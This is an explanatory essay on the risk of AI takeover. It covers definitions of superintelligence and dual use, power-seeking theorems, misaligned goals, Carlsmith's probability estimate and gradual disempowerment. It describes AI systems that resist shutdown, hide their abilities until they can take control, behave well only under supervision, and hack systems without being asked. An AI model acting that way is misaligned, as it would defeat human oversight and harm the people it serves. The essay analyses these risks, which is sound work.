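# Artificial superintelligence as a takeover risk, and AI as tool and weapon

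## What superintelligence, takeover and dual use mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Some researchers and company heads fear that such a system could take control of society, either by force or because people hand it one decision after another. Others worry more about the people who will control it. A third group thinks people will always control AI and can use it as a tool or a weapon, as they have with earlier technologies. These groups often use the same few terms to mean different things.

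### AGI, superintelligence and "powerful AI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence, is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. The term is known for being vague, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to define it precisely. It describes an AGI as matching or exceeding a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. To measure this, an AI system takes the same batteries of cognitive tests that people take, and the results are combined into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 means AGI.

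Most writers take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats his 2014 definition, which covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify because it excels in only one domain. The definition doesn't specify the system's goals, so it allows for a perfectly obedient superintelligence, whether or not one is likely.

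Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers a more concrete description. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists risks to civilisation that begin at a level he calls "powerful AI". Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It has every interface available to a person working remotely, including keyboard, video and internet access, and can use them to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It can work alone on tasks that last days or weeks, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can run existing robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, on separate tasks or together, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

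Amodei summarizes his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people. At a hundred times human speed, they would do as much as a hundred million. Much of that speed would be wasted where work has to wait for physical processes, such as cells growing or concrete setting, and Amodei allows for this. His definition still differs in kind from Bostrom's. It doesn't require a single copy to *greatly* exceed humans at virtually everything, because the number and speed of the copies compensate.

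### What counts as a takeover

A takeover is a lasting shift of control over society's main functions from people in general to either AI systems or a few people who command them.

The word "lasting" excludes many episodes in which people lose control of an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that sorts such episodes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). If an AI system blacked out a country until engineers shut it down, the episode would score high on severity but low on persistence, making it a catastrophe but not a takeover.

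The phrase "people in general" also matters. Bales remarks in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from a democracy's. Not every concentration of power counts as a takeover, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, even for AI that works exactly as its operators intend, anyone who infers permanent disempowerment from concentrated power still has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

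Two questions then sort the scenarios: who ends up in control, and how control gets there.

In the best-known scenario, AI systems quickly gain control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) traces this account to writers including Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord. The scenario often depends on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

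AI systems could also end up in control without an uprising. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which firms replace human managers with AI to avoid falling behind competitors, and armed forces do the same because an army without AI would lose. Nobody intends to surrender authority, but after enough of these decisions, society can't switch the systems off, just as it can't switch off its power grids. This is called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small, individually reasonable transfers of work and decisions to AI.

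The new rulers might instead be human. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, describes a small group using AI with strong hacking skills to seize autonomous weapons that a state has already deployed. The group might need only a fraction of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a slower process in which AI systems displace human workers and most people lose political influence along with their economic influence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described an outcome in which voters grow richer and go along with the change, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public gets to read.

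| Who ends up in control | By seizure | By gradual transfer |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | AI systems overpower or outmanoeuvre people, perhaps within a short time | Firms, armies and governments delegate until nobody can take decisions back (*Superintelligence Strategy*) |
| A few people | A small group stages a coup with AI in place of soldiers and officials (Forethought) | Owners of AI systems come to make the decisions that matter, behind working elections (80,000 Hours) |

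The distinctions in the table are less sharp than they look. *New 80k problem profile* notes that what ends as a power grab may have begun as a slow erosion of checks and balances. The rows can also overlap, since a ruler who relies on AI advisers for every decision may have little power beyond the title.

Several related terms cover only part of this table. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, so it belongs to the upper row. It does not describe a successful AI-enabled coup, which is dangerous because the plotters control their systems well. Uuk and colleagues, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, distinguish passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions until these become too complex or opaque to oversee. In the active form, the system itself works around human oversight or resists it.

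The usual explanation for active loss of control is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that robustly pursues its developers' goals stays controllable, but a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. They use "power-seeking" in a technical sense, based on instrumental convergence rather than ambition. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as resources and continued operation.

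P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a poor measure of takeover risk, because a takeover could leave everyone alive and comfortable, and a plague engineered with AI could kill billions without a takeover.

### Two senses of dual use

In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. A machine tool that cuts parts for airliners, for example, can also cut parts for missiles. Most writing on AI uses the term more broadly, for anything that can be used for both benefit and harm. In this sense, a program that writes persuasive letters is dual-use if a fraudster can use it, even if it has no military use.

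In October 2023, Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the broader sense a legal form in the United States by defining a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (without people labelling the data for it), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and is applicable across many contexts. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The size requirement excludes small specialist models, however dangerous their speciality. A model that meets the definition counts even if its developer releases it with safeguards against misuse.

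The order gives three examples of dangerous performance. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It might also permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

That last example differs from the other two. A model that helps a novice make nerve gas does harm only if some novice wants nerve gas, but a model may evade human control without anyone wanting it to. The wording doesn't specify whether a user escapes oversight with the model's help or the model escapes by itself. So even the official American definition of dual use was not limited to people using AI as a weapon.

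President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later order, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, treats advanced AI systems as "potential dual-use tools". The order does not require them to be licensed. It creates a category called the "covered frontier model"; in ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Under the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The scheme is voluntary, so developers may choose whether to ask for a ruling while a model is still under development and whether to give the government access to it.

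### Tool, weapon and agent

A single skill, finding flaws in software, illustrates three roles that AI can play. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to search its code. The system reports a bug that would let outsiders read patient records, and engineers fix it. Here AI is a tool, because it does only what its user directs. Now suppose a criminal uses the same system to search the same code and steals the records. AI has become a weapon, a system that a person uses to harm or coerce others. The extra ability the criminal gains from the system is called uplift.

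In a third version, a researcher gives the system a medical question to answer and leaves it to work overnight, without mentioning the hospital's security. The system works out that the hospital's records would help, finds the bug and breaks in, though no one asked it to. It has acted as an agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal over time.

All three have happened in some form. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using AI, mostly to scale up the preparation of attacks. The report also found it difficult to restrict such uses without slowing defenders, who need to find the same flaws first. ABC News, in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), reported two examples of the other roles: hackers had used Anthropic's AI against about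 30 companies and government agencies, and in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own models had broken into outside organisations. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the cases disclosed in July.

The phrase "tool and weapon" leaves out AI as an agent, because both words imply a user who picks the target. If a person always picks the target, the familiar remedies are to keep the system away from bad people, punish those who misuse it, and arm the defenders. None of these helps much in the third version, where the researcher meant no harm and gave no harmful order.

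An agent is still a tool, and a very useful one, if all its steps stay within what its user wanted. That boundary is hard to draw because users seldom spell out everything they want. Uuk and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that a system which follows orders to the letter is unsafe, since some instructions do damage when taken literally. Others, such as "Disobey me," are impossible to follow. A safer system has to work out what people probably meant. But the more freedom it has to interpret instructions, the harder its actions are to predict, and people cannot reliably control a system whose actions they cannot predict.

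AI that is not an agent could also make a takeover possible. Oligarchs and coup plotters need AI that obeys them, and a society could hand over its decisions to systems that never exceed their instructions. Of the four cases in the table, only seizure by AI systems clearly requires AI that acts against the wishes of everyone in charge of it. ABC News divides doomsday scenarios into those where a self-improving superintelligence controls people and those where rogue states or other bad actors use AI. That is a fair account of the public debate, but it omits gradual transfer.

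### Turing, Wiener and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described how this could happen.

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can produce things people did not put into it, and that its makers cannot always step in and change its course. He gave the example of a draughts-playing program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it, with tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener's larger point was that a machine may act so fast that people, though able in principle to understand and correct it, manage to do so only long after it has finished. He imagined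 a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when an operation is too fast to interrupt, people must be certain beforehand that the goal they have given the machine is the one they want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

The machine in Wiener's bottle factory does what it was built to do, and the damage comes from its speed and a badly chosen purpose. His example is therefore closer to the modern idea of misalignment than to stories of robots that rebel. But Wiener did see a tension in wanting a clever servant. In a comparison with slavery, he wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together.

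The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of runaway growth. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. Good called the first such machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote that line usually omit the condition, which an article in Gizmodo includes. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) also claims that human survival depends on building one early.

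Müller and Bostrom quote a poll, published in 1973, of 67 British and American specialists in or near machine intelligence. One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

### What AI can do in December 2026

No system yet meets Bostrom's definition, but parts of Amodei's description now fit products on sale. The strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Its abilities remain uneven. *A Definition of AGI* found that the AI of October 2025 was narrower than well-educated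 people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks, and the number of such tasks has grown a great deal since. In September 2026, Amodei warned in remarks carried by ABC News that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

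## The view that a superintelligent AI could seize control by itself

Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents leaves open why any AI system would try to take over. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads, have worked on that question longest. They argue that a system far more capable than people, built with today's methods, would pursue something its developers did not intend, find people in the way, and be able to remove them, even if nobody programmed it to be hostile.

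In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the title's conclusion largely through parables, and one of the book's three parts tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. This approach makes the case vivid but hard to test. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* sets out the reasoning more directly.

### Intelligence does not settle goals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. This claim, called the orthogonality thesis, challenges the common hope that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would also see that it should be kind.

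*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that greater intelligence wouldn't give an AI system better goals. It uses the example of a system programmed to lose at chess. A smarter version would get better at losing. It might learn exactly what people mean by "good", but that knowledge wouldn't make it start trying to win, or to relieve poverty. MIRI makes the same distinction between knowledge and values for existing systems, which can answer an ethics test as their developers would like without having the values that the answers express.

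The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible in principle. As Carlsmith points out, it is compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and certain goals in practice. Developers also don't choose goals at random, since they train systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful. So the thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee safety, but we can't use it to predict which goals real systems will have.

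### Different goals, similar means

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some aims serve almost any goal, which would let us predict something about a system's behaviour without knowing its goal. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so almost any task gives it a reason to stay on. A system also has a reason to keep its goal as it is, because one trying to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone changes its goal.

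MIRI argues that an AI system could seize control without feeling fear or ambition. It compares such a system to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because captures help it win. MIRI uses "goal-oriented" to mean only that a system keeps steering the world towards a particular outcome when something gets in the way. Its essay argues that being good at long tasks is nearly the same thing. An AI system that can finish a large engineering project despite setbacks must be able to work around obstacles, and a person who wants to stop it is also an obstacle.

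The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the takeover argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The takeover argument depends on the third, but most of the usual examples support only the first. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

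The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) replies that an artificial agent wouldn't automatically acquire a human lust for power, but wouldn't automatically acquire fairness or compassion either. This reply is fair but limited, and it makes the outcome depend on whether training can supply the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to replace the intuition about power with mathematics. They studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones.

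They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

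Suppose, for example, that each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average value of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states can choose the better one, so its power is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3.

The main proof works by swapping rewards. If an agent does best by shutting down under some reward function, exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could settle gives a function under which it does best by staying on. Every function that favours shutdown has such a partner, so functions that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. The imbalance grows with the number of alternatives. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and could settle in any of a thousand states, one of them shutdown, then shutdown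 is best in only one in a thousand of the ways to assign a thousand different rewards to those states. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed, because dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open.

Turner and colleagues proved that in finite worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which in many such worlds means avoiding shutdown. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, not to how likely developers are to choose one of them, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good one. They only conjecture the further step that matters for takeover, in which agents gather resources at everyone else's expense.

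Real AI systems also aren't optimal. Training adjusts a network towards behaviour that earned more reward in the situations it met. This can produce habits that score well but aren't the best possible policy even in those situations, let alone in new ones. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and look for similar tendencies in a wider range of decision-makers. Their argument depends on how easily a change of settings can redirect a system from one outcome to another. Turner now says on his website, TurnTrout, that focusing on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about alignment.

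Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, approached the gap differently. Training rewards never determine a single goal, because many goals fit the same rewards and differ only in situations that training didn't cover. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that an agent that has learned one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown if it faces that choice in a new situation. The result depends heavily on one assumption. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes, Krakovna and Kramar put no further constraint on which of the fitting goals the agent learns. If training favours some of those goals over others, as it surely does, counting them gives much weaker evidence of what the agent will do.

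Thorstad shows how fragile such counts are by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either engineers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, which nobody believes, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

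Instrumental convergence survives in a narrower form. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumptions about rewards and assumes only that an agent maximises the expected value of some unknown goal. He finds that two options often can't be ranked by power. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants protection from the few bad ones, whereas an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the few good ones, and these are different kinds of power. But no such agent would prefer anything to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. So instrumental convergence predicts little about an agent with many rivals, and more about one with a real chance of controlling everything. Tarsney adds that he hasn't shown that the goals of real systems are anything like random.

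### Why training might instil the wrong goals

MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty, because developers can reward behaviour but have no method for writing a goal into a network or checking that it is there.

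The usual analogy is with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes. It produced a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once led people to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. People also use contraception, even when they understand what evolution selected them for. MIRI expects AI training to work similarly, giving a system proxies for the intended goal that no longer serve that goal once the system has new options.

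Small experiments have produced errors of this kind. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he doubts that the example applies to more advanced systems, because the agent was very simple and was trained on very little data. A language model trained on most of what people have written is much less likely to make that mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

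This is weaker evidence than it looks. A question in a chat window tests little more than whether a language model can recognise mass murder as wrong, which nobody in the debate doubts. A system with bad goals would have good reason to give the same answer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could reinforce such goals. The system behaves well because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the reward it earns strengthens the goals that led it to behave well. Once it detects that training is over, it has less reason to hold back.

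If that is right, no test on a weaker system, or in a setting where takeover is impossible, can fully settle what a stronger system would do when takeover is possible. MIRI concludes that developers would have to succeed on their first critical try. Thorstad's basic complaint still stands, however. It is plausible that training leaves some mismatch between a system's goals and the goals its developers intended, but the argument requires a mismatch so severe that the system would accept the loss of human control to achieve its goals. The key-collecting agents are not close to demonstrating a mismatch that severe.

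### From the wrong goals to control

A badly misaligned system would still need the ability to overpower humanity. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be at least comparable to Amodei's "country of geniuses" running at ten thousand times human speed, which is about two hundred years of thinking a week. Because experiments can be slow, it would rely on simulation and on machinery or engineered microbes small enough to test quickly. It would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, and it could prepare many plans at once, only one of which would have to work. This ability to overpower humanity is called a decisive strategic advantage, and MIRI thinks it would follow soon after the first superintelligence, especially if AI were by then improving AI.

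One objection is that a superintelligent AI could trade with people instead of seizing control. Economists have known for two centuries that even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the stronger party may gain still more by taking what the weaker one has. A comparable case is that people stopped feeding and housing horses in exchange for their work once they had cars.

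In Carlsmith's version, many misaligned systems could gain power together by paying people, persuading them, breaking into computers, or selling useful services. He doesn't assume that a single system dominates the world or that abilities jump suddenly. He also thinks people might well contain the early failures. Accidents changed the course of nuclear power in several countries, and a frightening enough incident with AI could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. But he worries that these corrections might come too slowly, or that competition would push developers to keep deploying systems without fixing the underlying fault.

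The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, presents the argument as a story. An American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and each generation helps to build the next. An early generation is mostly aligned. Its successor is misaligned but doesn't plot against anyone, and the one after that deliberately works against its developers. Researchers find evidence of this, but a Chinese rival is close behind, and in one of the two endings the company's leaders decide not to slow down. The system then designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins the trust of the government and the armed forces and oversees the construction of a robot economy. Once it no longer depends on human workers, it kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down, rebuilds its models so that people can follow their reasoning,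 and keeps control.

The scenario's year, 2027, was its authors' single most likely date for the decisive advances rather than a firm prediction, and their median estimates were somewhat later. In late 2025 they delayed their forecasts for the full automation of coding by several years, to around 2030 or later, and in spring 2026 they reversed part of that delay. The argument depends less on the dates than on the order of events, in which nobody finds proof of hostile intent until the system is too useful to give up.

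### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate step by step how likely this is. He asked whether, by 2070, misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

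| Premise, given those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
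| Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. Most people who disagree with him will disagree about the middle figures. He gives the alignment premise only 40 per cent because ordinary testing should expose many faults before release, and companies have reasons to avoid deploying something dangerous. He gives the premise about disempowerment 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control.

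Because the figures multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the overall estimate. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder than Carlsmith did, and puts the third premise at 80 per cent, gets about 10 per cent overall. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which supports the first two premises. A reader who treats both as certain and leaves the rest unchanged gets 9.9 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

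One objection is that this method makes almost anything look unlikely. People hesitate to call any premise near-certain, so every extra premise lowers the total. Six premises at 90 per cent each come to 53 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and part of his complaint is that people don't really imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the later ones. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and tried compressing the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to his first figures and was trying to keep the two sets consistent.

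The objection is strongest for the fourth and fifth rows. Someone who takes seriously a world in which safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look safe, and companies have strong reasons to deploy the dangerous ones anyway, might put both premises at 90 per cent. The total would then be 16 per cent. But a forecast with only one or two premises can make it hard to see how many separate things have to go wrong. The fallacy is a reason to recheck each figure, but it doesn't show that the correct total is high.

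Another objection is that the six premises describe only one route, and misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of them were false. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, or a system without all the listed abilities might seek power anyway. Carlsmith agrees, and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He would add only a percentage point or two for the missing routes, and says he would worry much less if he learned that any of the premises was false. He deliberately leaves out routes that involve human misuse of AI.

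Uncertainty about the inputs matters more than either objection. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He also suspected a bias in the other direction, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The calculation is most useful for finding which premise two people disagree on.

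### Amodei's objection and the replies

Amodei, who heads an AI company, accepts much of this view. He thinks his "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He also rejects the argument that an AI, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has nowhere to get a murderous impulse from, and points out that developers have already seen AI systems deceive and scheme in tests. But he disagrees that training will inevitably, or even probably, produce systems that seek power.

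Amodei's main objection is that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out to be wrong. He singles out what he calls a hidden assumption, that an AI system must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal and choose every action by its consequences. Anthropic's researchers find instead that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text it learns from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these. Training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

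He then raises a weaker worry that he thinks is harder to dismiss. AI models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of those behaviours will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might even pick up a hunger for power from fiction, as a personality trait rather than a calculated strategy. The danger can be real even if all of this is unlikely, and it does not depend on any single story being right.

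Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. Writers describe a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to explain, but one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred such things, would have just as little use for people. This answers Amodei's objection to assuming a single goal, but not his objection to assuming that the AI chooses every action by its consequences. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz addresses the second objection in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that power is also useful to a system guided by virtues or rules, unless those rules directly forbid seeking it, and he calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man.

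One segment of Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a discussion with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, applies the same label to the charge that pessimists think doom is inevitable. The label is only partly fair. MIRI says that safe superintelligence is possible in principle and that governments could prevent the catastrophe by halting development. But it also says we should expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and its research leaders put the chance above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. Amodei's objection to that level of confidence applies whether or not pessimists call doom inevitable.

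The remaining disagreement is about how AI systems change as they become more capable. Mowshowitz thinks the mixture of personalities in current models reflects their limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced system would lose it and act close to optimally. Amodei expects character to last, and Anthropic's training methods rely on shaping it, but he too says models become more coherent as they learn to complete longer tasks. Both expect today's models to be messy, so that messiness doesn't favor either view. A better test would be whether it shrinks as systems take on work that lasts weeks or months.

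## The view that societies could hand control to AI step by step

Companies will give AI systems work that lasts weeks or months if it saves money, whether or not those systems have goals of their own. Some researchers think this could be enough to end human control, because people would lose influence once institutions no longer needed them for much.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this view in his 2019 blog post *What failure looks like*. He argues that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure over those that matter more. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety. As AI gets better at improving the numbers, society might drift away from the goals those numbers were meant to measure. Christiano adds a worse possibility, in which training also produces systems that seek influence, leading to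 a sudden breakdown.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control without any such power-seeking, even if AI improved only in small steps and each system did what its operators asked.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, at least roughly. First, people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reasons to keep them healthy and educated even when they make no demands. This need is easy to underrate because every society so far has had it. It has limited how long a regime could ruin its own population and survive, though it has not prevented atrocities.

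In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour. So people are both the main customers and the main suppliers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, workers may have no such tasks left to move to. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals. Students and employers might also stop investing in a skill years before AI had mastered it.

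In the milder version of this future, people grow richer through shares or public payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. This outcome requires much more to go wrong, because people would have to lose their property and welfare payments as well as their wages.

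The argument about culture relies on an analogy with evolution. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write and recommend material, and may one day make up much of its audience, so a harmful ideology could spread even if its human followers fared badly. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small early example in "Sydney", a moody, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour. Sydney is therefore at least as good an example of people correcting a problem, and the cultural part of the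 argument has the least evidence behind it.

States depend on people for money, force and administration. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply an order leniently or refuse to carry it out. An automated army or civil service might never refuse. It could also make protest less effective by predicting unrest and stopping it early. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help.

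Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between these three systems through the same connections that might be expected to keep them in check, such as state regulation of companies and the restraint of public opinion on the state. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Repairing one system can also shift the problem to another. A government that supports people who have lost their wages protects them from the market but makes them dependent on the government.

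### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $600 billion goes to wages and $400 billion to profits, and the government taxes both at 30 per cent. AI then doubles output, but wages fall to $200 billion and the rest goes to firms that own AI systems. This example is invented and leaves out other taxes.

| $ billion a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
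| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 540 |
| Total revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

Before the change, a health programme that cost $30 billion a year and raised wages by a fifth would add $120 billion to wages and $36 billion to tax revenue, more than paying for itself. After the change, it would add only $12 billion in tax, $18 billion less than it costs. The government could afford the programme more easily, since its revenue would have doubled, but it would have lost a financial reason to run it.

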